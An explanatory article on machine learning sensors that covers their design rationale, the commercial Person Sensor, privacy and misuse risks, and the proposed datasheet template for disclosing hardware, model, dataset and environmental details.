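# Vijay Janapa Reddi on machine learning sensors and their datasheets

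## What is a machine learning sensor, and why build one?

A machine learning (ML) sensor is an electronic component that contains a sensor, a small processor and a trained model, and passes on only the model's result. Just as a temperature chip reports a temperature, an ML sensor might report that a person is present, or that someone has said "off". The rest of the device never handles the pictures or sound. The idea comes from a group of engineers at Harvard and Stanford, including Vijay Janapa Reddi, a Harvard professor of electrical and computer engineering. Reddi co-founded MLCommons, a consortium that benchmarks ML hardware, and started an online course on TinyML, which is machine learning on very small, low-power chips. The course has reached more than 100,000 learners, according to Reddi's *Curriculum Vitae*.

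Pete Warden, the first author of the original proposal, led Google's work on running its TensorFlow software outside the cloud. In an interview with Software Engineering Radio, Warden shares credit for the word TinyML with Evgeni Gousev of the chip company Qualcomm. Warden also describes working on devices with as little as 64 kilobytes of memory, and says the model that detects the wake word for Google's voice assistant fits in 30 kilobytes. The other authors include Matthew Stewart, Colby Banbury and Brian Plancher, all at Harvard when the work began.

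*Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) set out the design in June 2022. A year later, *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) proposed a template for the document that should accompany each sensor. The two papers are easy to confuse because the 2022 paper already contained a one-page mock-up of a datasheet. A short article for a wider computing readership followed in the November 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Barnard College, where Plancher now teaches, dates its publication to 20 October.

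### Sensor 1.0 and its problems

*Machine Learning Sensors* calls the usual way of adding machine learning to a device "Sensor 1.0." A camera or microphone sends its raw data to the application processor, the main chip that runs the device's ordinary software, and the model runs there as part of that software. In 2023 lecture slides with the same title, Stewart calls this the "classic" TinyML paradigm.

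Engineers rarely collect training data with the exact camera that the finished product will contain, and cameras differ in field of view, shutter time and white balance, just as microphones differ in sampling rate and gain. A model trained on one camera's pictures and run on another's will probably be less accurate than it was in testing. This is an example of domain skew, a gap between the training data and the data a model receives in use. A team can correct for it by running the model on the final hardware with representative data, measuring the accuracy, and then retraining the model or adjusting the sensor. But manufacturers choose sensors project by project, according to price and availability, so each project team has to repeat the correction. If the camera and the model came as one part, a single team could do this work once. That would only correct skew caused by the hardware, though,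 and not skew caused by the surroundings, such as smoke in a room that was clear in the training pictures.

The model also takes up a lot of the processor's time. Many small devices use cooperative multitasking, in which each task runs until it hands the processor to the next. This works well when tasks are short, and ordinary embedded code seldom needs more than tens of thousands of processor cycles before it returns. A single layer of a neural network may take hundreds of thousands of cycles, and a full run of the model may take millions. On a chip that runs at 100 million cycles a second, ordinary code occupies the processor for a fraction of a millisecond, while the model may block all other tasks for tens of milliseconds. Engineers can add handovers inside the model's innermost loops, but then the code has to save much more of its intermediate state at each one. Stewart and colleagues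 report that one run of the face-finding model in a commercial person detector takes 140 milliseconds, even on a chip dedicated to the job.

Firmware for small devices usually ships as one block, with the operating system, network code and application compiled together, so engineers can't easily test one module alone when something goes wrong. Warden and colleagues face this problem when they supply a wake-word model as a software library. If the customer's product misbehaves, the customer suspects the library. The library may be too slow, or the customer's own code may leave it too few free cycles. The only workable way to find out, in the authors' experience, is to reproduce the customer's entire program on a hardware simulator. Memory faults are just as hard to trace, because cheap chips do little to stop one module from overwriting another's data.

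All of this requires engineers who understand both embedded systems and machine learning, and they are scarce. The person who designs the model has to know which operations the target chip supports and how much memory is free, while the person who installs it has to judge whether a wrong answer comes from bad input, a bug in the ML software or a misread output. Companies can split the job between two specialists, but the authors call this onerous and risky because the two must exchange so much information. In the Software Engineering Radio interview, Warden gives the example of a team that managed it, the Google group behind MobileNet, a well-known family of small image models. Its model designer sat in the same room as the people who wrote the low-level code. In the abstract of a 2022 talk for the Stanford MLSys Seminar, Reddi puts more emphasis on barriers in the hardware and the data: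 tight memory, the variety of microcontrollers, fragmented software and a lack of large relevant datasets.

Warden and colleagues present these problems as lessons from their own deployments and don't quantify the time or money lost to each one. The closest thing to market evidence is an anecdote in Warden's June 2022 blog post, *What are ML Sensors?*, about visiting an appliance manufacturer in China to promote TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software library for running models on tiny chips. The staff said they didn't know how to open a Python notebook, the basic working document of machine learning, and asked whether Warden could just give them a voice interface or something that reported when somebody sat down in front of the TV. Warden concluded that many of the firms with most to gain would never integrate a library, however good the tools, but that they already knew how to buy a component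 and solder it in.

The story is probably representative, but it concerns only one manufacturer, and Warden had a stake in the conclusion. He co-founded Useful Sensors to sell such parts. According to the electronics retailer SparkFun, the company dates from March 2022, three months before the paper.

### Two definitions

The authors' alternative, "sensor 2.0", moves the model off the application processor and encloses it with the sensor. The 2022 paper defines an ML sensor as a self-contained system that runs a model on the device to turn observations of something "complex" in the physical world into "useful information", which it passes to the rest of the product through a "simple" interface. The authors concede that "complex" and "simple" have no precise meaning here.

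The 2023 definition, which Barnard College reproduces in its announcement of the *Communications* article, also starts with a self-contained embedded system that processes sensor data on the device. It adds two conditions. The sensor must keep its data processing "logically" separate from the device's main processor, and the rest of the device may receive only what the model puts out.

The 2022 definition describes a convenient part, and the 2023 definition adds that the part must withhold its raw data. A camera module that labels what it sees and also streams the video over a simple cable could meet the 2022 definition, which doesn't forbid the video, but it would fail the 2023 one. The 2022 paper did argue at length that raw data should stay inside the sensor for privacy, but its definition didn't include that requirement. The 2023 definition is looser in one respect, because the word "logically"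 allows a separation that isn't physical, whereas the 2022 paper requires separation in hardware. Stewart still used the 2022 definition in the 2023 slides, and the datasheet paper uses a similar one, with "high-level information" in place of "useful information".

### From three pins to a serial link

The running example in all the papers is a person detector. In its ideal form, it has three pins and a small opening for a lens. Two of the pins supply power and ground. The third pin's voltage goes high when the sensor detects a person and stays high while anyone remains in view. An engineer who wants a screen to wake when someone approaches can connect that pin to the screen's controller without needing to know anything else about the sensor.

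A small camera inside the sensor feeds a microcontroller or a digital signal processor (a chip built for the repetitive arithmetic of sound and images). At regular intervals, the processor takes the latest frame, runs the model on it and sets the pin. Warden and colleagues add an optional near-infrared lamp for dark rooms and an optional accelerometer, which uses gravity to detect which way up the picture is.

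A single pin has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. A model of this kind produces a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to count as a detection. With one pin, the sensor's maker sets that threshold for every product, though the designers of a burglar alarm and a desk lamp would be unlikely to choose the same value. The two person detectors that Stewart and colleagues examined both go beyond the three-pin design and send their results over I²C, a common two-wire link between chips. Their own open-source detector transmits one byte, a confidence score from 0 to 255, and leaves the threshold to the buyer. The commercial one, the Person Sensor from Useful Sensors, reports the number of faces, their locations and, optionally, their identities. It also keeps a simple signal pin, which Useful Sensors says in its guide is needed only to wake a sleeping system. Warden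 had already imagined this combination in the 2022 blog post, with one pin for presence and I²C for pose, activity and identity.

The 2022 paper sketches three more sensors:

- A tap sensor uses an accelerometer and a gyroscope to notice a finger tapping the case of a device, and raises its pin for perhaps 200 milliseconds. It works like a push button that needs no hole in the case. Working out where the tap landed is possible too, but only for a model that has been fitted to the shape and material of that case.
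- A voice sensor recognises a few commands. For "on" and "off" one pin is enough, high after the first and low after the second; a longer list needs I²C. The authors warn that a short vocabulary is not much easier than general speech recognition, because the model has to reject every word and fragment that sounds like a command.
- A display reader points a camera at the numerals on an old instrument, such as a soil-moisture analyser, and sends the reading onward as two 32-bit numbers, one for each side of the decimal point.

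These are sketches, and the last one is inconsistent. The authors want eight digits on each side and a minus sign, in a format that uses four bits per digit. Eight digits fill all 32 bits, which leaves no room for the sign.

### The case for modular parts

Warden and colleagues want to keep the interface simple even though the processor inside could do far more. They think letting buyers reprogram the part or swap its model would be a mistake, though a tempting one. Every setting multiplies the number of configurations that testers have to check and buyers have to understand. Because a self-contained part takes more effort to build than a one-off integration, they also ask for evidence that more than one product will use a sensor before anyone builds it.

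They allow one partial exception, which they call calibration. A farm, for example, may want to detect rodents rather than people. Engineers can often adapt an existing model to a new target with fairly little data by retraining only its last layers, a technique called transfer learning. Loading the new parameters into the sensor widens its interface, so the authors would prefer that this be done in the factory.

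Interchangeable parts matter most to manufacturers. Person detectors from different suppliers may differ in sensitivity, performance in dim light and response speed, but the authors see no reason for them to signal in different ways. If they all signalled alike, a manufacturer could change supplier without redesigning the product. The two detectors in the datasheet paper have the same physical connector and overlapping voltages, but one sends a single byte and the other a structured list of faces, so a buyer who swapped them would have to rewrite the software that reads them. Stewart calls for standard interfaces and data formats in a slide deck, and ML Sensors, the authors' project site, still lists a universal interface among its open challenges.

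A manufacturer also needs a fair way to compare suppliers, so the paper proposes conformance tests. A tester places the detector at a set distance from a calibrated monitor, shows it labelled pictures, and counts the correct detections and false alarms. The authors admit that this version ignores room lighting and infrared. It also uses flat images at one distance instead of real people at varying distances. Still, it would give buyers a measurement independent of the suppliers, which they don't have for a model embedded in firmware.

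The most ambitious argument for machine learning sensors is that they can be combined. In a house full of voice-controlled devices, "off" is ambiguous, and people soon tire of saying "living room lights off". The authors propose a gaze sensor, built much like the person detector, whose pin goes high when somebody looks straight at it. A light switch with both a gaze sensor and a voice sensor can respond only to the person who is looking at it.

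The two signals have to be joined carefully because the voice pin stays high after "on" until the sensor detects "off". If someone says "on" to a different lamp, this lamp's voice pin goes high as well, and a circuit that only waited for both pins to be high would switch the lamp on at the next stray glance, maybe an hour later. The product's designer has to check the gaze pin at the moment the voice pin changes. If each sensor catches 90% of cases and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches about 81%, while false alarms become much rarer. That may be a good trade for a light switch. The paper lists testing each part separately among the benefits of composition, but those tests will not show whether the misses are unrelated. A dark, noisy room could make both sensors fail together.

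### Cost, power and one model for many products

Warden and colleagues acknowledge that cost is a main objection, since an ML sensor adds an extra processor and makers of embedded devices argue over differences of a few cents. They reply that some customers will gain more from the new function, and save more on software development, than the part costs. They also expect prices to fall as chip makers build computing into camera modules and suppliers spread the development cost over many buyers.

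The parts lists in the datasheet paper give a rough idea of how much the extra processor adds to the cost. Bought one at a time, the open-source detector's components cost $14.51, including $8.90 for the camera and $1.00, or about 7%, for the microcontroller. The commercial detector's parts cost $30.97 on the same basis, including $14.50 for its more capable processor. Make:'s *Useful Sensors Person Sensor* gives a retail price of only $10 for the finished module, so single-unit prices are a poor guide to the cost of production in volume.

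Two other products with processing beside the sensor cost more. DFRobot, a hobby electronics supplier, sells a module for $14.90 that recognises five hand gestures and detects up to ten faces within three metres. The Raspberry Pi AI Camera, built around Sony's IMX500 image sensor, cost $70 at its launch in September 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Raspberry Pi and Sony Combine to Create an AI-Powered Camera Module* (2024), and SparkFun's *Raspberry Pi AI Camera* page lists it at $90.15. It is a different kind of device, with 12 megapixels and a choice of models. According to SparkFun, it also sends pictures to the host computer with the model's results attached, so it would not count as an ML sensor under the 2023 definition.

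Although ten to fifteen dollars is cheap for a prototype, it is a lot for an appliance. In the Software Engineering Radio interview, Warden estimates that a coffee machine selling for under $100 can hold perhaps $15 to $20 worth of parts. Keurig puts a small vision model in many of its machines to recognise the coffee pod, using hardware that he guesses costs about 20 cents. A company with Keurig's volumes and engineers has little reason to buy a finished module, but the appliance maker in Warden's story might have reason to buy one at a bulk price well below retail.

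Power consumption is the harder objection. TinyML devices are meant to use less than a milliwatt on average, so that they can run on a battery or on energy collected from their surroundings. The authors accept that a second processor will use more energy at first, and they expect early buyers to plug their products into the mains. They predict savings in the longer run, because a chip built for one task can be more efficient than a general one, and a sensor that monitors on its own lets the main processor sleep until something happens.

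Both detectors in the datasheet paper draw 40 milliamps, which at 3.3 volts is 132 milliwatts, and Core Electronics' *Person Sensor by Useful Sensors* page lists 150 milliwatts for the commercial one. Both figures are more than a hundred times the TinyML target. A battery that holds six watt-hours, roughly a pair of AA cells, would last 40 hours at 150 milliwatts and about eight months at one milliwatt. The Person Sensor has a standby mode, in which it stops looking until the host requests a single reading, but the host has to wake up to make that request. The authors expect to save power by having the sensor wake the host instead. There is also a trade-off between price and power. Warden estimates that a microcontroller that runs on a milliwatt or less costs about a dollar, and that a ten-cent one uses perhaps 50 milliwatts. Both detectors are designs from 2023 or earlier, so their figures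 don't reflect any later improvement from the specialised chips that the authors predicted.

The last objection is that one model may not be able to serve many products, as the scheme assumes. Warden and colleagues give the example of a person detector that learns from pictures taken at eye level and fails when someone mounts it on a ceiling, where it sees only the tops of heads. Unfamiliar clothing or fog could cause similar failures. As evidence that general models can work, they point to cloud services that detect faces or transcribe speech, whose providers don't know what customers will use them for. But those services run on large computers, which weakens the comparison. Warden says tiny models have "no capacity to spare", and a model needs spare capacity to handle a wide range of conditions.

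The authors conclude that only building the sensors and watching the results can answer the question. The 2022 paper suggested using an accelerometer to work out which way up the camera is. For the first commercial example, Useful Sensors instead prints the product's name on the circuit board and asks customers to mount it so that the writing is the right way up.

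## Does keeping raw data inside the sensor protect privacy?

Household devices mostly use cameras and microphones to answer simple questions, such as whether anyone is in the room. Warden and colleagues consider these answers generally harmless, because they leave out who the person is and what else people said. The raw images and audio are far more sensitive, but an ordinary device keeps them in memory that all of its code can read, and the operating systems of small devices usually can't restrict access.

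Anyone who wants to confirm that such a device isn't spying therefore has to audit all of its software, including network code from outside suppliers, which remote attackers can probe for weaknesses. The audit has to be repeated after each update, because the update may open a leak, either by accident or because someone inside the company wants one.

The application processor can't read an ML sensor's memory, so an auditor only needs to check the code inside the sensor and what comes out of it. Warden, who thinks of personal information as "toxic waste", had earlier explored TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips that isolates part of a processor for sensitive data. A separate chip is a simpler barrier because it shares no memory with the rest of the device.

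In their 2022 paper, Reddi and his coauthors call this separation necessary but not sufficient. They also expect manufacturers to make inspection easy, for example by choosing a microcontroller with no radio, so that an auditor can rule out wireless leaks by looking up the part. The auditor may still have to read the source code. Reddi and his coauthors expect a small self-contained program to take less time to check than a library built into a larger program, but they don't compare actual audits.

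### No network and no updates

Many microcontrollers that could run an ML sensor come with Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. Warden and colleagues think including one is a bad idea, because it gives attackers a way in and makes a confident audit very hard. They would also make the sensor's software impossible to update, which they admit "may seem perverse". An audit covers the code as it was when inspected, so it stays valid only if nobody can change the code afterwards.

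The drawback is that the sensor's mistakes can't be fixed. The authors single out concept drift, in which what a model is meant to predict changes over time and its accuracy falls. For example, a face detector trained on bare faces would do worse once people started wearing masks. Without a network connection, the manufacturer might not find out. Security flaws would also remain in every unit sold. The authors accept these drawbacks because they think privacy guarantees take precedence, but they don't propose a remedy for drift, which leaves the owner to replace the part.

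Calibration, the partial exception that lets a farm detect rodents instead of people, is hard to reconcile with this rule. The authors call its risk manageable because an upload would change only the model's parameters, not its code. But the parameters determine what the sensor reports. New ones could make a sensor that detects people detect only certain people, and an auditor who had checked only the code would miss the change.

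In their November 2023 article, the authors are less strict. A manufacturer could still load the model in the factory and leave out the hardware for updates, or the sensor could have a secure network connection for updating its firmware and model over the air in rare circumstances. Updates would allow repairs but weaken the audit, because an auditor could vouch for only one version of the firmware. After that, the owner would have to trust whoever controls the updates. The authors mention TrustZone and similar protections as a possible addition, but say that most chips of this size have too few resources to run them.

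### A picture through one pin

Three years before the paper, Warden (2019) suggested tighter limits in *How can we stop smart sensors from spying on us?*. The sensor would have a program that nobody can rewrite, no radio, and too little memory to hold more than one 320-by-320 video frame or a few seconds of sound. A person detector's single pin would change at most once a second, "to make it harder to sneak out information".

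A rough calculation shows how much that last limit matters. The open-source detector built by Stewart and colleagues shrinks each picture to 96 by 96 greyscale pixels before it runs the model. At one byte per pixel, that is 9,216 bytes, or 73,728 bits. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensor so that it sends this picture through the pin, one bit at a time, to a program on the main processor that collects the bits. At one bit a second, the transfer takes about 20.5 hours. Without the limit, the pin could send 100,000 bits a second, a rate a microcontroller can easily reach, and the transfer would take about 0.74 seconds. The 2022 paper's design has the single pin but no speed limit, so the pin alone would do little to stop a tampered sensor from leaking pictures.

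A slow pin isn't a complete defence either. A sensor that secretly leaks data could send a cropped face of 47 by 55 pixels, the input size of the Person Sensor's recognition model, in less than six hours. It could also send a conclusion instead of a picture. Identifying one of eight known people takes only three bits, which it could send in three seconds. The speed limit would also have to be part of a circuit that the sensor's program can't override.

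An I²C link can carry far more data. Stewart and colleagues give their link's speed as 100 kilobytes a second in the main text and 100 kilobits a second, the usual figure for I²C, in the sensor's datasheet. Ignoring overhead, the same picture would take about 0.09 seconds to send at the first speed and 0.74 seconds at the second. The Person Sensor's link runs at up to 400 kilobits a second. Sending the sensor's normal 39-byte report seven times a second uses about half a percent of that capacity.

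The main processor could reject anything that doesn't look like a normal report, but the sensor could still send picture data disguised as face positions. Each report has 16 bytes for face positions, enough to send the 9,216-byte picture in about 80 seconds.

With I²C, the privacy guarantee depends on the firmware, so an auditor has to establish that the firmware never sends picture data and that nobody can replace it. The hardware separation still prevents a bug or break-in on the main processor from exposing the sensor's memory, but it can't protect anyone from a manufacturer that builds the sensor to leak data.

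### A day of honest readings

Even a sensor that outputs only what it is supposed to, through one slow pin, reveals some information. If a person detector monitors the hallway of a house and the main processor records its one-bit output once a second, a day's record is 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, slightly more than the single small picture above.

On a Tuesday the sensor's pin first goes high at 6:40. It goes high and low many times until 8:05, then stays low until 15:30, when someone comes home. The last long burst ends at 23:10, and two short ones follow at 2:15 and 4:30. Anyone with the record can see when the household gets up, how long the house is empty and that somebody was awake in the night. A month of records would show which days follow the same pattern, when the family went on holiday and whether the broken night was a one-off. A burglar would want to know when the house is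 empty, and an insurer might want to know about the broken nights. If only one person lives there, the record is about that person, even though the sensor never identifies anyone.

*Investigating Receptiveness to Sensing and Inference*, a 2012 paper on sensing in the home, cites an earlier study in which people listed household activities they wouldn't want recorded. The list included intimacy and confidential conversations, but also cooking and eating, depending on the context. Household data may also cover visitors, who may disagree with the residents about what is acceptable. The earlier study was about recording in general, so it doesn't show that people would object to a one-bit log.

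Warden and colleagues are probably right that a single reading is harmless, but their design doesn't control what happens to readings after they leave the sensor. A lamp that uses each reading and then discards it poses little risk, but a networked thermostat with an identical, fully audited sensor could store the readings for years.

### The Person Sensor

In *Launching Useful Sensors!*, Warden (October 2022) introduced the Person Sensor as an attempt at the first commercial application of the ML sensor approach. He had a stake in the company and wrote the product's manual.

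The Person Sensor reveals a lot more than whether someone is present. According to Useful Sensors' *Person Sensor Developer Guide*, it reports up to four faces at a time, giving each one's location, a confidence score, a size that roughly indicates distance, and whether the head is turned towards the camera. Face recognition starts only after the main processor tells the sensor to remember someone. The sensor then compares the largest face in view with those it has stored and returns a number from 0 to 7.

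The number is arbitrary because the company doesn't want to expose biometric data. The company describes a face as "like a web cookie that you can never clear". The arbitrary number prevents one product's records from being matched directly with another's, but it doesn't make people anonymous to the product itself. A television that displays "Who is this?" when it registers a viewer can store a name next to the number.

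The guide promises only that the module is "as resistant as possible" to anyone who wants the raw images. Only data derived from those images is available. Developers can't change the firmware or the model, because that could allow unchecked changes in the sensor's behaviour. CNX Software pointed out at the launch that this also means buyers can't get firmware updates.

However, the main processor can switch on face recognition, register the next face the sensor detects, and turn off the green light that shows when the sensor has detected someone. An attacker who took over the main processor could use these documented commands to log who is at home, with the light off and without needing a picture. The guide is also inconsistent about whether the sensor keeps face registrations after a power cut by default. According to the text it does not, but according to the table of settings it does.

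The sensor's design is meant to make an audit possible. According to the datasheet that Stewart and colleagues published for version 1.0, the security company Kudelski Security audited the sensor, but the datasheet doesn't give the findings. Its parts list includes a microphone, which neither the privacy label nor the developer guide mentions. The microphone may well be inactive, but a buyer would want to know that a camera module contains one.

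Around December 2023, version 2.0 of the Person Sensor replaced the camera and the processor. The new processor was the ESP32-S3. Espressif's *ESP32-S3 Series Datasheet* lists built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which the 2022 paper had advised against, but *Make:* lists the Person Sensor as having neither. Both listings can be correct, because a board can leave a chip's radio without an antenna or switched off in software. Still, an auditor could no longer rule out wireless leaks just by looking up the chip, and an audit of version 1.0 would not cover the new board.

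The product seems to have disappeared since then. In March 2025, a customer complained in the SparkFun forum thread *If I order Person Sensor by Useful Sensors part # SEN-21231* that the sensor was discontinued and that the company's website no longer mentioned it. The customer wanted the design released so others could make the sensor.

Useful Sensors is now called Moonshine AI and develops speech software that runs on the user's device. In July 2025, it announced investments from the venture capital firm Wing VC and IQT, a non-profit investor for the US national security community. Warden was still chief executive in May 2026, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Moonshine AI*, and gave a talk that month on building a voice agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 without the internet. Running the agent this way also keeps speech out of the cloud, but the model runs on a general-purpose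 computer, where other software may be able to access the microphone.

### Many sensors at once

Reddi, Warden and several of their co-authors took a broader look at the risks with researchers from Intel Labs, Santa Clara University and the University of Virginia. Stewart, Moss and colleagues (2024), in *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, argue that people who manage the risks of AI pay too little attention to the physical devices that collect its data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in March 2025. The 2024 draft sorts sensors into five types, mainly by their connectivity and by where the processing happens:

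| Type | Where the model runs | Where the raw data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No model | Stays local unless someone deliberately transfers it |
| Internet of Things (IoT) | Usually no model | Over the internet, usually to central storage |
| AIoT | On a remote server | Over the internet to that server, in full |
| Edge AI | On the device and a nearby one, such as a phone | May leave the device, raw or processed |
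| TinyML | On the device | Normally stays there, and only a result leaves |

An ML sensor is a strict version of the last type. The authors rate all five types against the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The characteristics include validity, safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements.

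TinyML sensors do well on privacy and on resistance to network attacks, for the reasons given in 2022. They do worse on most other concerns, often for the same reasons. A sensor with no connection can't report that it is failing, and nobody can recalibrate it remotely. Compressing a model to fit a small chip tends to worsen its existing biases, and the chip's limited resources make those biases hard to test for and correct once the sensor is in use. Because manufacturers often develop the sensor and the model together and then leave both unchanged, the authors call for especially careful documentation. Someone with physical access to the sensor may also be able to extract the model.

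The draft then discusses risks that the NIST framework doesn't fully capture. One comes from sensor fusion, or combining data from several sensors to infer something that no single one could reveal. The 2022 paper presented much the same ability as a benefit, with its light switch that combines gaze and voice. But it creates a problem for privacy, because each sensor can pass its audit while the combination reveals more than any auditor considered. With a presence detector in every room, a landlord could work out how many people live in a flat and where they sleep.

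Consent becomes harder too, because people can't agree to a sensor they haven't noticed, and these are small enough to go almost anywhere. Even if each one came with a notice, nobody would have time to read them all. Refusing may not help either, since data from people who agreed can be used to infer things about those who didn't. The authors add that people who believe they are under surveillance may change their behavior even when they are mistaken. A sensor that never sends out its pictures could still have this effect, because it looks like any other camera.

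Stewart, Moss and colleagues, several of whom proposed the ML sensor design, nevertheless call it "a strong starting point". The design limits what each device reveals, but it could also increase the number of devices. Stacey on IoT, a publication about connected devices, raised this problem when the Person Sensor came out, noting that Warden was adding to the spread of cameras that worried him by making a camera module that was small, cheap and easy to use. Stewart, Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the sensor-filled world they describe is still a future scenario, that some of the risks are speculative, and that their list came from a single workshop.

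### Misuse

Warden and colleagues also consider how people could use ML sensors to do harm. The sensors could guide a missile to its target. They could set off a landmine or home-made bomb when a person approaches, or only when someone of a particular demographic group does. Organisations could use sensors that distinguish between ethnicities or gender presentations to discriminate on a massive scale. A repressive government could install microphones that alert it when somebody says "democracy", "abortion" or "human rights".

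Keeping the raw data inside the sensor prevents none of this. The listening device could send a single bit, never release a recording and still lead to an arrest. The authors acknowledge that such uses are possible without ML sensors, but say that the design could make them more efficient and widespread. Fixed firmware helps in some cases, because a buyer can't easily retrain a sealed person detector to pick out an ethnic group, but the landmine can use the detector as sold.

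The authors also expect some manufacturers to exploit the trust the design creates. A company might advertise on-device privacy but leave its microphone accessible to the main processor, through carelessness or on purpose. The authors recommend public datasheets, outside audits and recognised certification to address this.

Keeping raw data inside the sensor protects much less against determined attackers. Distributors such as DigiKey and Mouser would sell the sensors cheaply to anyone, so the authors say that screening customers "will not be possible". Even if a seller turned someone away, that person could buy an everyday product and take the sensor out, which is easier when the sensor is a separate module. The authors conclude that society would have to rely mainly on investigation and enforcement, as it does for other electronic parts with both civilian and military uses.

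## What does a datasheet for a machine learning sensor disclose?

An engineer choosing a temperature chip starts with its datasheet, which lists the supply voltage, the power consumption, the temperatures the chip can withstand, the smallest change it can detect and how often it takes a reading. The engineer can use these figures to judge whether the chip suits a product, and anyone with the right instruments can check them later.

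An ML sensor needs all of this too, but hardware figures don't show how often the model will be right. The datasheet for the open-source person detector that Stewart and colleagues built gives an operating range of −20 °C to 85 °C and a light range of 100 to 10,000 lux. Those numbers describe the circuit and the camera. The hardware could work across both ranges and the model could still miss people in hats, if few appeared in its training pictures. The same datasheet lists outdoor use as a feature, although direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, ten times the stated maximum.

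In 2022, Warden and colleagues made transparency one of their five design principles for ML sensors. They argued that every ML sensor should have a free, public datasheet that covers the model and its data as well as the hardware.

### What the template borrows

Researchers had already designed documents for parts of this problem. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record a dataset's intended use and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. A dataset nutrition label condenses similar information into a standard summary. Neither covers models trained on the data.

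Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, report how well a trained model performs under the conditions its users are likely to meet. But a model card doesn't describe the camera that will feed the model or the chip that will run it. IBM's FactSheets, which are suppliers' declarations about AI services, also leave out this hardware.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a two-layer security and privacy label for connected devices. The short layer goes on the packaging or the shop's web page and covers matters such as what data the device collects and whether it works offline. A web link or QR code leads to a longer layer for experts. Neither layer covers how accurate the device is.

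Stewart and colleagues combine these documents with an ordinary hardware datasheet, arguing that an ML sensor needs a single document because its model and hardware can't be judged separately. They also add end-to-end performance (how well the whole device works in real conditions) and a fuller account of environmental impact.

### The template's four parts

The datasheet first covers the hardware, with a description, diagrams, electrical limits, the communication link and any standards the device meets. A buyer can use the electrical limits to check whether the device will run on the product's existing power supply. The open-source detector, for example, accepts 3.5 to 5.5 volts with its onboard regulator on, and 3.0 to 3.6 volts with it off. Qwiic, SparkFun's plug-in version of I²C, supplies 3.3 volts, so a buyer who powers the detector through its Qwiic connector would have to switch the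 regulator off.

The security and privacy part uses the Carnegie Mellon label. For the open-source detector, the entry on outside checks is "No security audits". The label also lists "No security updates", which would be a warning sign on a networked camera, but an ML sensor has fixed firmware by design. A buyer who compared the two labels could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The dataset and model section begins with a nutrition label. The detector's training pictures come from Visual Wake Words, which its creators derived from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. According to the label, the dataset contains information about people who didn't consent, and nobody currently maintains it. A company's lawyers would want to know this before approving a product that contains the model.

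The model's own entry gives its results on stored test pictures. The version that runs on the chip classifies 75.5% of them correctly. It misses the person in 25.1% of pictures that contain one and raises a false alarm on 23.9% of those that don't. Compressing the model to fit the chip lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it raised the false alarm rate from 20.7% to 23.9% and lowered the miss rate from 26.8% to 25.1%. A datasheet that gave only the overall accuracy would not show these changes.

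A buyer still can't work out from these figures how often a lamp will come on in an empty room. The detector takes a picture every second, so a false alarm rate of 23.9% would mean a false alarm about every four seconds if the errors were independent. They aren't, because an empty room looks much the same from one second to the next. The sensor might raise no false alarms for days in one room and raise them constantly in another, where it mistakes a coat on the door for a person.

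The datasheet helps a buyer set the threshold for a detection by plotting how misses and false alarms trade off as the threshold changes. Stewart and colleagues put the best value at 0.52 if both errors matter equally, which is about 133 on the sensor's scale of 0 to 255, assuming the scale is linear. A buyer who minds one error more than the other can use the same curve to choose a different value.

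The last part covers end-to-end performance and environmental impact. The performance entry shows that the detector does markedly worse at three to five metres, which matters to anyone planning to mount it at the end of a corridor. No test on stored pictures would have revealed this. The environmental entry breaks down the carbon footprint by component and shows that most of it comes from the power supply and the camera, so a designer can see where a change would help most. The authors wanted to include other harms, such as nutrient pollution of fresh water, but their suppliers' data weren't freely available.

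### From mock-up to template

The datasheet's headings have changed little since 2022. *Responsible AI via Sustainable and Privacy Preserving EdgeML* (Plancher, 2023) lists ten, all of which the original paper had described. That paper's one-page illustration combined features and data from several sources, so it didn't describe an actual sensor.

The June 2023 version replaced the mock-up with a datasheet for a sensor the authors had built. This was harder because they had to train a model, list and price every part, and recruit volunteers to stand in front of the device. In February 2024, Stewart and colleagues arranged the headings into the four parts above and added a second datasheet, for the commercial Person Sensor. They formatted this version as a submission to the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper's identifiers are placeholders,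 so the formatting doesn't show that the conference accepted it.

The October 2025 revision has more authors and a wider scope. It adds the FAIR principles (data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) and discusses streaming data and regulatory audits. Scientists developed the FAIR principles for data that people want to share, so the principles fit an ML sensor's training set and its stream of results better than the pictures it takes.

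Both 2024 examples are cameras that detect people, and the authors acknowledge that the template needs testing on other kinds of sensor. For medical devices, they suggest adding sterilisation procedures and biocompatibility (whether a material is safe in contact with the body). A voice sensor would presumably need results for different accents and levels of background noise.

### A commercial datasheet

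The Person Sensor is a better test of the template than the open-source detector, because its maker, Useful Sensors, had trade secrets to protect. But it is only one case, and Useful Sensors had more reason than most companies to fill in the template properly, because Warden was involved in both the company and the template.

| Heading | Open-source detector | Person Sensor, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
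| Hardware | Parts list with prices | Parts list with prices |
| Compliance | Claims to meet RoHS and GDPR; no outside certificate | Same claims; one outside security audit |
| Security (ten entries on the detailed label) | At least six "Not disclosed" | Eight "Not disclosed" |
| Dataset | Public and named | Proprietary; about 30,000 images with 300,000 labelled faces |
| Model | Accuracy, misses and false alarms | Precision for finding faces; no error rate for recognising them |
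| Environmental impact | Carbon estimate covering 10 of 13 components | Carbon estimate covering 8 of 11 components |
| End-to-end performance | Results from tests with volunteers | Results from tests with volunteers |

The hardware entries are thorough for both sensors, but the security entries are mostly empty. The undisclosed items for the Person Sensor include how the company handles vulnerability reports. Its label also marks what the device infers about its users as "Not disclosed", although the datasheet advertises face recognition on its opening page.

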